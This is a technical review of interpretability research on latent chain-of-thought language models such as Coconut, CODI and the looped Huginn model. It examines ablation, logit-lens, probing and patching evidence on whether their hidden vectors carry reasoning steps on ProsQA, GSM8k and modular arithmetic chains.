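The models normally produce six vectors before a marker ends the latent reasoning. In the early-stopping test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker after zero to five vectors and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. For models that write out their steps, the researchers removed whole steps instead. The table gives the average share of the reasoning that models based on GPT-2 small needed before their answer stopped changing.

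| Dataset | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| PrOntoQA | 47% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The latent models based on Llama 3.2 1B also needed almost none of their vectors on the two logic datasets. In a second test, the researchers replaced each vector with the average for its position, which removes any information specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic datasets changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, while accuracy on GSM8k-Aug fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

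Yet Coconut on GPT-2 answered 98.0% of ProsQA questions correctly, while a model trained only to give answers scored 76.0%. The difference seems to come from training on written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-mode version of this model, in which every mode shared the same training, scored 94.2% with and without the vectors. In the original Coconut results, a version with the same staged training but no vectors scored 95.5%, close to Coconut's 97.0%, while a version with vectors but no staged training scored 76.1%.

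The three-mode Coconut model on GPT-2 gained nothing from its vectors on GSM8k-Aug either, solving 22.1% of problems with them and 22.4% without. The separately trained Coconut model solved 33.1%, but its accuracy fell by 26.0 percentage points when average vectors replaced its own. A model can therefore depend on its vectors even if a similar model does not, so researchers need to test whether the vectors are necessary in the same trained model whose vectors they want to interpret.

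### The case for parallel search

Hao and colleagues had explained Coconut's success on ProsQA differently. They proposed that a vector can represent several categories, unlike a written step, which has to name one, so the model could follow many paths at once. In one question, Alex belonged to four categories. When the researchers made the model write its next step after one vector, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus", one of the four. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. The model seemed to have kept grimpus as an option even though it had given lempus a higher probability. Exploring all the one-step options before the two-step ones is called breadth-first search.

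The best case for this idea comes from Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), who proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer with only two layers can search this way. In their construction, the vector after c rounds is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over every v in V_c

Here V_c is the set of names reachable within c steps, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the vector for the name v. In the full question, Tom is also a dumpus, so V₁ contains Tom, terpus and dumpus. V₂ has seven names, including fompus, gerpus and lorpus, because every terpus is also all three. V₃ has nine, including lempus, each with a weight of 1/√9, or one third. Scrompus has a weight of zero, so the model picks lempus. The number of rounds depends on the longest distance between connected names, whereas the best known method with written steps needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of names.

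Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps. It answered almost all of them correctly, while models that wrote out their steps or answered directly got about 75% right. Its vectors were more similar to reachable names than to unreachable ones, and most similar to names on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why training might produce this pattern. In a simplified model, the preference for any one local match stays limited, so the search does not narrow to a single branch too early.

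These results concern small models trained from scratch, whereas the original Coconut was a fine-tuned GPT-2. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compared the two cases. Removing the vectors from four fine-tuned models lowered their ProsQA accuracy by at most 1.0 point, and in fine-tuned GPT-2 the logit lens showed the final answer dominating from the first vector onward. In a two-layer model trained from scratch, removing the vectors lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, and the vectors gave weight to both the correct next category and its wrong neighbours. Guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%, so without its vectors this model probably often named something else, and part of the fall reflects an unfamiliar format. Still, the vectors' contents and the effects of removing them both support parallel search in this model and count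 against it in the fine-tuned ones.

Training from scratch did not always make the model depend on the vectors. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the network deeper and narrower while keeping its total size fixed, a 12-layer version scored 72.4% with vectors and 70.0% without. They suggest that fine-tuned models fail to search in parallel because ordinary pretraining teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers.

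The probabilities for lempus and rorpus therefore need another explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Hao and colleagues made the model continue a written solution, as it had been trained to do, instead of asking for its answer. The model could have produced sensible next steps even if it already had the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the same search-like pattern in their model with pause tokens, which passes no vectors from one round to the next. That model scored 95.4% on ProsQA, and 95.6% after they removed the pause tokens.

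### How a model can answer without following the path

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a shortcut that solves every PrOntoQA question by moving at each step to the category that leads directly to the most others. This is also the category that the prompt mentions most often, so a model could succeed by counting words.

The shortcut on ProsQA is less clear, but Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) found strong evidence of one in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They changed a single link in each question so that the other candidate became correct. For Tom, "Every brimpus is a lempus" could become "Every brimpus is a scrompus". This was possible in 405 of 500 test questions. Of the questions each model had originally answered correctly, the model with written steps switched to the new answer on 72.5%. Coconut switched on only 16.6%, although it had the highest accuracy on the original questions.

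Coconut had followed these changes more often earlier in training. As vectors replaced the second and third written steps, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but how often it switched fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. ProsQA's structure suggests one possible shortcut. The correct candidate descends from Tom and the wrong one from a different starting point, so they belong to largely separate families of categories. A model could choose the candidate whose family overlaps more with Tom's, and changing one link would leave most of that overlap in place.

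A different training schedule can make a model depend on its vectors. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), the researchers kept reusing examples from earlier stages and, early in training, taught the model to predict only the next step. The model answered 93.6% of ProsQA questions correctly, but only about 4% when they added noise to its vectors. This drop shows that the model uses its vectors, but the noise test can't show whether it follows several paths at once or only one.

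Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, describe Coconut's vectors as uninterpretable placeholders. Aswal and colleagues' results fit that description on ProsQA, where removing the vectors lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 97.8%, but not on GSM8k, where accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. The form of the question may contribute to this difference. Jin and colleagues trained separate models on GSM8k problems with two answer options and on the same problems without options. As training went on, noise in the vectors changed fewer answers in the models trained with options and more in those trained without them.

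### Working backwards from the answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore searched for solutions only on GSM8k-Aug. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The search runs backwards:

1. Apply the logit lens to each vector and to the answer position, and keep the ten highest-ranked tokens.
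2. Check that 70 is among the ten at the answer position.
3. Look for 30 and 40 at earlier positions.
4. Look for 10 and 3 at positions before the 30, and for 5 and 8 at positions before the 40.

For Coconut on GPT-2, this search succeeds. The lens shows 3 and 10 in the first vector, 30 in the second, 5 and 8 in the fourth, and 40 in the fifth. Across all the problems this model answered correctly, the success rate depended on the criterion:

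| What counts as a complete trace | Numbers the vectors must show for Carmen's gold trace | Problems with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| The gold trace | 3, 5, 8, 10, 30, 40 | 54% |
| The gold trace or a listed alternative | 3, 5, 8, 10, 30, 40 | 65% |
| The same, but the prompt can supply numbers | 30, 40 | 93% |

The first change corrects a fault in the test, since a model that takes another valid route should not count as a failure. The second is also reasonable, because the model can read the 10 and the 3 in the prompt, but it makes the test much easier. Carmen's problem now requires two numbers instead of six, and a typical two-step problem requires only one. With this criterion, the success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 was 99% on two-step problems and 38% on five-step problems. For the other three models, the overall rate was 65% to 71% when the prompt's numbers did not have to appear in the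 vectors and 8% to 17% when they did, so their vectors mostly show results and not the numbers that produced them.

A search through lists of ten tokens might succeed by chance. To check this, the researchers searched for five traces of the same length from other problems. Even with numbers from the prompt allowed, they found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists do not contain enough numbers to match arbitrary solutions. However, those traces have little to do with the problem about Carmen's puzzles. A harder comparison would combine her own numbers wrongly, as in 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15. If 80 and 15 appeared almost as often as 30 and 40, the vectors would contain products of the numbers in the prompt, not a solution.

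The search also found a correct trace for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. It found traces less often for these problems than for those the models got right, partly because of how the method works. A correct answer passes the second step automatically, but when a model answered incorrectly, the correct answer was in the top ten only 47% to 56% of the time. When it was in the top ten, the search found the rest of the trace in at least 40% of cases.

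Finding a trace does not mean that the model followed it. In one of these problems, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, evidently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still found the gold trace, because the vectors contained the 40 and 60 was among the top ten at the answer position.

The search can also miss a valid solution. In a problem about crabs, the gold trace has two steps, 36 + 40 = 76 and 76 + 46 = 122. The vectors showed 36 and 46 but no 76, which suggests that the model added all three numbers in one step. This solution was not among the alternatives because every alternative had as many steps as the original.

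### Working forwards without a gold trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method, forward chaining, to interpret an answer when the gold trace may be absent. It treats the highest-ranked whole number in each vector as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced that number, and tests those calculations by changing the prompt.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One of the vectors showed 17, which could be 22 − 5, but also 5 + 22 − 10. The researchers changed one number at a time and ran the model again:

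| Change to the prompt | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Number in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

After finding a calculation for each vector, the method starts from the calculation that gives the final answer and works back through the results it uses. For Ali, this produces 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

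The researchers applied the method to 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each a single token. They tried to verify each step three times. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one attempt, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% is the most informative figure, because the wrong calculation for Ali's 17 passes one attempt. It may be too low, though, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake on a changed problem while using the same method. Verified traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for this model's wrong answers. They were also up to 49 points less common for Coconut on Llama, even though Llama is the larger model.

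Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the traces either method finds. Forward chaining is stronger evidence than a single match because it shows that the number in a vector changes as the calculation predicts. But changing the 5 in the prompt affects every part of the model that depends on it. The answer could come from a separate calculation, with the 17 as a by-product, and the step would still pass all three attempts. To test whether the model uses the 17, a researcher could leave the prompt alone and change the 17 in the vector to 18. If later steps use that number, the answer should change from 390 to (22 + 18) × 10 = 400.

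### Reconstructing the written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make a stronger claim, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps and that editing them can improve a model's answers. They tested Coconut and CODI on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For 1,000 GSM8k training problems, they ran a model on the written solution and saved its final-layer activation at the end of each step. They then averaged the latent vectors that they matched to that step and trained a linear map f to bring the two together:

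L = 1 − cos(f(z), c)

Here z is the averaged latent vector, c is the activation for the written step, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. Applying the map to z raised this similarity by 0.61.

That comparison shows that the map has some effect, but not that z contains the particular step. Activations at the ends of steps may all be similar, so a map that always pointed towards their average would score well. A researcher could check for this by training the map on mismatched pairs, with vectors from one problem and steps from another. If the similarity remained high, it would depend little on the step's content. The map also needs testing on new problems, because z and c have 4,096 entries in the larger models. A linear map could therefore fit about that many pairs exactly, and 1,000 word problems provide only a few thousand steps. Chang and colleagues also applied the logit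 lens to the vectors, and the top token matched the written step 38% of the time. They report this only as better than random, which is a weak comparison when some numbers and symbols are common in every solution.

Their interventions give little evidence that answers depend on these steps. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Inserting the vectors from another problem changed 2.5% of answers. The probabilities moved towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, which they interpret as the transfer of a reasoning plan. But if movements in either direction were equally likely, we would expect about 50%.

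Small edits designed to favour the correct answer had more effect. One edit moved an early vector in the direction calculated to most increase the correct answer's probability, and this changed 24.1% of answers. The result shows that the vector can influence the output, but the same procedure would work on any activation with some influence, whether or not it represented a reasoning step.

Chang and colleagues also used the map to edit vectors, moving them towards the activations it predicted for written steps. On GSM8k, this raised the accuracy of Coconut on Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 51.9%. They tried four other edits, based on similar solved problems, the correct answer's gradient, the model's word vectors, and a learned measure of progress towards the answer. All five edits raised accuracy across three models, both training methods and four datasets, with gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points in the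 120 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains. But the edits are based on different ideas and help by about the same amount, so the benefit may come from something they share, such as a small shift in the vectors, and not from the reasoning steps that the map is supposed to recover. Chang and colleagues do not report edits of the same size in random directions, which would test this.

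## A modular arithmetic chain of adjustable length

Word problems usually have only a few steps, whereas Liang and Pan tested CODI on a chain of calculations whose length they could set. The input is a list of numbers from 1 to 49. The first number is the starting state, and each later number updates it:

s₁ = x₁

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For x = (7, 9, 6), the first state is 7. The second is 14, the remainder when 7 × 9 + 1 = 64 is divided by 50. The third is 35, the remainder when 14 × 6 + 1 = 85 is divided by 50. The answer is 35 and the known intermediate is 14. Liang and Pan count this as two hops, and each additional number adds another hop.

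Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) introduced the task in *Iteration Head*, using remainders after division by 11, and trained transformers to write out every state. These models can read the previous state in their own text, find the next number in the list and combine the two, whereas a CODI model has to do the same work in its activations.

Liang and Pan's model has three layers with two attention heads each and was trained only on this task. The teacher's text was the list of states, and the student had the usual six latent vectors. The training data contained 2,500 lists of each length. There are 117,649 possible lists of three numbers, so memorised answers can't explain success on new lists.

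### Two routes to the answer

Liang and Pan used the logit lens, linear probes, activation patching and attention maps, which show how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the bridge state (14 in the example) an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the latent positions, compared with 0.02 for a uniform guess among the 50 possible states.

The probes also recovered the state, but they are weaker evidence than the lens. Liang and Pan trained and tested them on about 5,000 problems, minus those the model got wrong, and the first two numbers can form only 2,401 pairs. If the problems were split at random, up to three quarters of the test problems would begin with a pair that also occurs in the training set. A probe could then memorise the pairs, as may have happened in the earlier version of Kudo and colleagues' study of equations. The lens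 could not, because it is untrained.

The last number, 6, was hardly decodable at the latent positions, but a probe could decode it at the marker that ends them and at the answer position, which attended strongly to the 6 in the prompt. So the latent vectors carry the 14, and the model brings in the 6 only when it answers.

To test this, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latent positions and the markers on either side of them. On problems the model had solved, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then restored access to one position at a time.

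Another test used pairs of problems with the same last number but different bridge states, such as (7, 9, 6) and (3, 5, 6). The second problem has the states 3, 16 and 47. If the activation that carries the 16 is copied into the first problem, the answer should change from 35 to 47.

| Position | Accuracy with access to this position only | Answers that changed to the other problem's after a swap here |
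|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent vectors | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| First latent vector | 87% | 80.1% |
| Second | 97% | 71.5% |
| Third | 94% | – |
| Fourth | 80% | – |
| Fifth | 47% | 0.5% |
| Sixth | 28% | None |
| Marker after the latent vectors | 4% | None |

The opening marker shows why both tests are useful. A swap there nearly always changed the answer, but the marker alone was of almost no use at the answer position. The model apparently uses the marker to produce the latent vectors and then reads the state from them. A swap at the marker might also carry over 3 and 5 before the model has multiplied them, which would still lead to 47.

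### Decodable but idle

Liang and Pan also doubled one input, ran the model on the altered list, and restored activations from the original run one position at a time. When they doubled the second number, restoring the first two latent positions gave the largest recovery. When they doubled the last number, restoring the latent positions gave almost no recovery, but restoring the answer position brought back the correct answer.

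The bridge state stayed decodable at the late latent positions, but swapping it there hardly ever changed the answer. The answer depended mainly on the early latent positions.

However, the late copies are partly usable, so "idle" may overstate the case. The model still solved 28% of the problems with access to the sixth vector alone, and 47% with the fifth alone. A swap at the fifth position leaves the original state in the first four, which seem to outweigh the swapped one. Swapping the early positions while keeping the late ones at their original values would show how much the late copies contribute when the two disagree.

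Redundancy of this kind doesn't explain every idle readout. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined recurrent networks that solve Sudoku puzzles, mazes and visual pattern problems. Linear probes could decode many task variables from the networks' states. But deleting the directions the probes used did about as much harm as deleting random directions, and much less than replacing a whole state. The probes may have labeled the state correctly without finding the part of it that the network uses.

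### Longer chains

Adding a 4 to the example gives (7, 9, 6, 4), with the states 7, 14, 35 and 41. At three hops, the lens usually showed both intermediates in order, with the first early in the latent positions and the second near the end. In some training runs, only the second appeared.

With four or more hops, the whole sequence of states was no longer decodable. In a five-hop problem, the fourth state was decodable in the early vectors and the fifth in the late ones, and the same was true of the sixth and seventh states in a seven-hop problem. Often only the last intermediate state was decodable, and this pattern held up to 31 hops. The patching results were consistent with the lens results, since restoring activations generally helped more when the altered number came later in the list.

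A shortage of latent vectors seems unlikely to explain the short sequence of states in five-hop problems, because the model has six vectors and these problems have only four intermediates. Liang and Pan also varied the number of vectors from 1 to 20, which didn't produce a longer sequence. However, they ran this test at 31 hops, where even 20 vectors are too few to hold the 30 intermediates at one per vector. Giving 20 vectors to a model trained on five or seven hops would be a better test.

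### What multiplication erases

Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model often doesn't need the earlier states. Suppose the next number is 10. A state of 14 becomes 14 × 10 + 1 = 141, which leaves 41, and a state of 19 becomes 191, which also leaves 41. The rest of the calculation is then the same for both. Multiplying by 10 merges the 50 possible states into five groups of ten, so the model needs to know only the group.

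Multiplying by x merges states in groups of d, where d is the largest number that divides both x and the modulus. If the modulus is prime, d is always 1 for the inputs used here. Two different states then stay different through any number of further steps, and the answer depends on the whole list.

Earlier numbers stop affecting the state as soon as the product of the later ones is a multiple of the modulus. For example, after a 10 and then a 5, the state is (10s + 1) × 5 + 1 = 50s + 6, which reduces to 6 whatever s was. The second column of the table gives the average number of random inputs, counting back from the end, needed for this to happen. The other columns give the accuracy of Liang and Pan's models on lists of up to 32 numbers.

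| Modulus | Inputs until the past is erased | Latent vectors | Direct answer | Written states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6.0 | 91% | 46% | 100% |
| 45 | 7.8 | 67% | 40% | 100% |
| 42 | 9.1 | 66% | 36% | 100% |
| 50 | 10.4 | 44% | 26% | 100% |
| 44 | 14.8 | 34% | 18% | 97% |
| 49 | 16.0 | 20% | 9% | 100% |
| 46 | 45.1 | 17% | 6% | 94% |
| 41, 43, 47 (primes) | Never | 8–9% | 2–5% | 100%, 29%, 91% |

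Accuracy with latent vectors and accuracy with direct answers both fall in exactly the order of the second column. This is stronger evidence for the compressibility argument than the contrast between prime and composite moduli that Liang and Pan emphasise. The modulus 46 is composite, but the model does almost as badly on it as on a prime, because only one possible input, 23, erases more than whether the state is odd or even. The low score for written states at 43 looks like the result of a failed training run, since the same method reached 100% at 41.

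The table doesn't show what the successful models do with the early numbers. A model could track the state throughout, or it could start from an arbitrary state about ten numbers before the end and usually be right. To find out, a researcher could keep the modulus at 50 but test the models on lists made only of numbers such as 3, 7 and 9, which erase no information about the earlier state. A model that ignores the beginning of the list would do much worse on these lists, while one that tracks the state should do about as well as before.

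### A chain of arbitrary functions

Changing the modulus also changes how hard a single multiplication is to learn. With a modulus of 41, the CODI model showed no reliable bridge state even at two hops, where it has hardly any history to retain. So Liang and Pan built a second task that controls the loss of information directly.

The task has 50 states and eight fixed functions, each a table that gives the next state for every current one. Some functions are permutations, which send the 50 states to 50 different states. The others merge some states by sending them to the same next state. The model reads a starting state and a sequence of functions and has to give the final state. Liang and Pan prove that if every function is a permutation, different starting states always lead to different final states, and no later function can remove a difference that an earlier one made. Once a function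 has merged two states, no later function can separate them.

They trained models with different shares of permutations and applied the logit lens to the latent positions:

| Functions that are permutations | 2 to 4 hops | 5 hops | 7 and 9 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All intermediates | All intermediates | Mainly the last |
| Some | All intermediates | The late ones | Mainly the last |
| All | All intermediates | No reliable sequence | Not even the last |

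The model handled permutations well at two to four hops, so the early failure with prime moduli probably came from the difficulty of multiplication itself. The results at seven and nine hops fit the argument that chains are harder to follow when nothing can be forgotten.

In the five-hop results, the model showed all the states when every function lost information. If it left out states because it didn't need them, it should have left out the most in this case. Information loss seems to make the chain easier to follow, and the model drops the early states only when the chain is still too hard. Liang and Pan likewise conclude that the turning point depends on how hard the task is relative to the model's capacity and training.

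The lens's task may also be easier when functions lose information. If a function has only two possible outputs, its name alone is enough to guess the next state at least half the time. A fair comparison would subtract the accuracy a tool could achieve using only the most recent function.

### Combining the updates first

For chains that lose nothing, Liang and Pan argue that the model must carry the running state through every step. Their theorem doesn't go that far. It shows that the answer depends on the whole history, but a model can use the whole history without computing the states in order. In the example, it could first combine the updates for 9 and 6:

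(9s + 1) × 6 + 1 = 54s + 7 = 4s + 7 (mod 50)

From the starting state of 7, this procedure gives 35 without the model ever computing 14. Like the rival procedures for ordinary addition, it gives the right answer for every input.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can follow any process with a finite number of states in this way. It combines neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. A list of 32 numbers would take about five rounds of combination instead of 31 updates in a row. Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts because they need few layers, although they are exact.

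Trained models do use such methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects. Every rearrangement is a permutation, so no step loses information in a way a model could exploit. They worked out what probes and patching should show for several algorithms. For instance, if a model applies one rearrangement per layer, states should become decodable at a steady rate with depth, while if it combines rearrangements in pairs, the sequence length it can handle should double with each layer.

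The models matched the second pattern, in some cases after first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. A tool for detecting the running state in the middle of such a computation could correctly find nothing, even when the model fully used every input.

### Choosing the right intermediate

The exact state can contain more information than the answer requires. In the original example, the last number is 6, and a bridge state of 39 would also give 35, as 14 does, because 39 × 6 + 1 = 235. The model needs only the remainder of the state after division by 25. If the last number were 10, it would need only the remainder after division by 5.

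Liang and Pan scored the lens on the exact state. A model that kept only the remainder needed for the final answer would score badly, even if it followed every step. A researcher can instead find the greatest common divisor, d, of 50 and the product of the remaining inputs, then look for the state's remainder after division by 50/d. A probe's mistakes are also informative. If the only remaining input is 10 and the model keeps only the necessary remainder, a probe might confuse 14 with 19, since both leave a remainder of 4 after division by 5, but not with 15.

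The same calculation matters for patching. Replacing 14 with 39 before multiplying by 6 should leave the answer at 35, so an unchanged answer would not show that the model does not use the state. The replacement has to differ from the original in the part of the state that affects the answer.

Citing the results can easily obscure this distinction. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) says that CODI relies on compression and "short-cut like pathways" for longer chains, and cites Liang and Pan for both. The model needs the last number for the final step of the intended calculation, so the direct route for that number isn't necessarily a shortcut. A missing early state also doesn't show that the model skipped a step. The model may have kept a coarser version of the state, combined the updates in another order, or ignored numbers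 that could no longer affect the answer. Only the last of these would make it fail on lists that erase nothing.

### From three layers to larger models

A small network is enough to refute a general rule, such as the assumption that a network uses every state that can be decoded from it. The point where the early states disappear is much less likely to generalize, since it changed even between versions of the same small task.

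Training also affects whether the states are readable. The late states remained decodable when Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns the student with the teacher, but were no longer reliably decodable when they also stopped teaching the model to write out the states. Models trained to answer directly, without latent vectors, varied even more. On five-hop problems, a three-layer model showed each state at the position of the next input, while a five-layer model showed hardly any.

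Experiments suggest that single vectors matter less in larger models. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one latent vector at a time to zero in CODI and Coconut models based on GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models, and fewer in the stronger ones. The effects often skipped neighbouring vectors, whereas in written reasoning each step mainly affected the next. When Aswal and colleagues patched the latent positions in the GPT-2 version of CODI one at a time instead of all together, each patch recovered little of the original output on word problems.

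These differences could come from the size of the model or from the task. A word problem may offer more ways than the chain does to recover a lost value from the prompt. Pretraining may also matter, because a pretrained model can already do some arithmetic. Training CODI versions of GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B on the modular chain, with the same lists and swaps, would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

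## Arithmetic in a model that loops its layers

A looped model reruns a block of layers at the same position before it produces a token, which researchers call recurrent depth. CODI instead passes a vector on to the next position. If a looped model works in steps, each intermediate value might become readable after a particular loop.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for steps like these in Huginn-3.5B, an open model with eight distinct layers. Two form a prelude that processes the prompt, four form the loop (R1 to R4), and two form a coda that turns the loop's output into a prediction. R1 receives the prelude's output as well as the state left by R4, so every loop gets the processed prompt again. With 16 loops, the usual setting in the study, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

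### Two lenses that disagree

The test set has 2,000 questions that combine three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" To keep Huginn from writing out its steps, the researchers told it to return only the final answer and gave it four solved examples that left out the steps. Huginn answered 19% of the questions correctly.

They read the state h at the last token after every layer, both with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which passes the state through the two coda layers (C) before the output matrix W turns it into token scores z:

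z = W · norm(C(norm(h)))

After R4, the coda lens gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped looping there. After the other layers, the lens feeds the coda a kind of input the coda never receives in normal use.

The two lenses often disagreed about the same state. These are their five highest-ranked tokens for one question on the last loop:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
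| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens after R4 were numbers or minus signs, compared with almost none of the logit lens's. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's output looks different because both R1 and the coda have to use it. A researcher who used only the logit lens after R4 would have found almost no sign of the arithmetic, so researchers need to check that a lens works at a given layer before treating its failure to find a value there as evidence that the value is absent.

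### Following two numbers through the loops

For the main test, the researchers kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and final answer were different single digits. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They tracked the ranks of both digits using the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, where each lens gave sensible output.

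If Huginn worked step by step, the 6 should have risen in the ranking before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the 7, the answer, generally ahead. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth loop. Lu and colleagues thought this might mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but left that question for later work. They concluded that there was little evidence of a readable chain of steps.

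The ranks are hard to interpret because the only comparison token was "the", and any digit should outrank "the" when the prompt requires a number. In the published examples, four or five of the coda lens's top five tokens after R4 on the last loop were digits. Since there are only ten digits, one with no role in the problem has almost an even chance of appearing there. Tracking such digits would have shown whether the 6 ranked higher than they did.

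Keeping only the 67 correct answers also helps only partly, because up to half of them could be lucky guesses. If the dataset's digits and operations are random, roughly 350 of the 2,000 questions have a single-digit intermediate and a different single-digit answer, and guessing among the ten digits would get about 35 of these right.

More loops barely improved Huginn's accuracy on harder problems. Without written steps, its accuracy on GSM8k rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and stayed between 4.6% and 4.9% up to 256. When it could write out its steps, it solved 24.9% of the problems under strict scoring of the answer's format and 38.1% under flexible scoring.

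### Why the steps might be missing

Huginn may not compute in steps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a cycle in which each loop repeats the stages an ordinary model goes through across its full depth. Once the states stop changing from one loop to the next, further loops can't add new steps. This would fit Huginn's scores, which stay flat beyond 32 loops, though a model could still take several steps before it settles.

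Alternatively, Huginn may compute the steps where neither lens can read them. Both lenses were applied only to the last token, but in (6 + 5) × 3 the model could add 6 and 5 as soon as it reached the closing bracket. The coda lens is also poorly suited to finding intermediates because, like the tuned lens, it is built to give the model's final prediction. Even a trained probe can miss a value that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested this in Ouro-1.4B, another looped model, using a digit copied from the question. At the last token, a standard probe identified the digit only 15% to 23% of the time. A probe that compared ten versions of the question, differing only in that digit, identified it 92% to 97% of the time.

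The simplest explanation is that Huginn is too weak at arithmetic to compute the intermediates on most problems. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) left Huginn out of its main experiments because of its limited reasoning. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026), its accuracy on multi-hop problems never exceeded 0.2% with anywhere from 1 to 256 loops. The low scores make this explanation likely, but they don't rule out the other two for the problems that Huginn can solve. We can therefore conclude little from the experiment about looped models in general.

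Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may be too subtle or distributed for their tools to detect, and suggest activation patching. On problems Huginn can solve, a researcher could copy the state from (2 + 7) × 4 into (6 + 5) × 3 and check whether the answer becomes 27, which is 9 × 3. The patch should cover the closing bracket as well as the last token. It should also cover several loops at once, because Huginn receives the prompt again on every loop and could restore the 11. In ordinary language models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching two sites together made the interaction they predicted over ten times more visible in 171 of 185 runs.

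A trained probe would be more informative on problems like (a × b) − c, because a linear probe can't compute the product exactly by itself.

### Looped models that can do the task

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used both methods on small looped models trained from scratch. The prompt lists in random order the links of a ring of 16 numbered nodes, and the model has to follow a given number of links from a starting node. If the ring contains 3 → 11, 11 → 6, 6 → 2 and 2 → 9, following four links from 3 leads to 9, and the known intermediates are 11, 6 and 2.

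In a model with four layers and eight loops, linear probes found the successive nodes in order, at roughly one hop per loop. A model with eight layers and four loops made several hops in each loop. An ordinary 32-layer model also solved the task, but on four-hop problems, probes could decode none of the intermediate nodes in its first 25 layers, then all of them by layer 30.

The logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, while the probes found every hop of four-hop problems in most runs. This makes it more plausible that the lenses missed steps in Huginn. But Huginn's training was also less likely to produce a regular sequence. It varied the number of loops between training steps and backpropagated through only the last eight, whereas each small model trained with a fixed number. The small models were also trained on problems with every number of hops,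 so each intermediate was the answer to a shorter problem they had learned.

To test whether the model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues copied them from a run with the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, a copy made after the second loop always led to the answer for the other starting node. In the third, this happened only for copies made after the sixth loop. The copied state therefore determines the answer, but it might carry the starting node rather than the node reached so far.

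A stricter test copied the state from a prompt with a different ring. If the state carries only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the links in its own prompt. It did so in only one of five training runs. In the others, the state may also have carried information about the ring it came from. The evidence that these models use the intermediates is therefore weaker than the evidence that they represent them.

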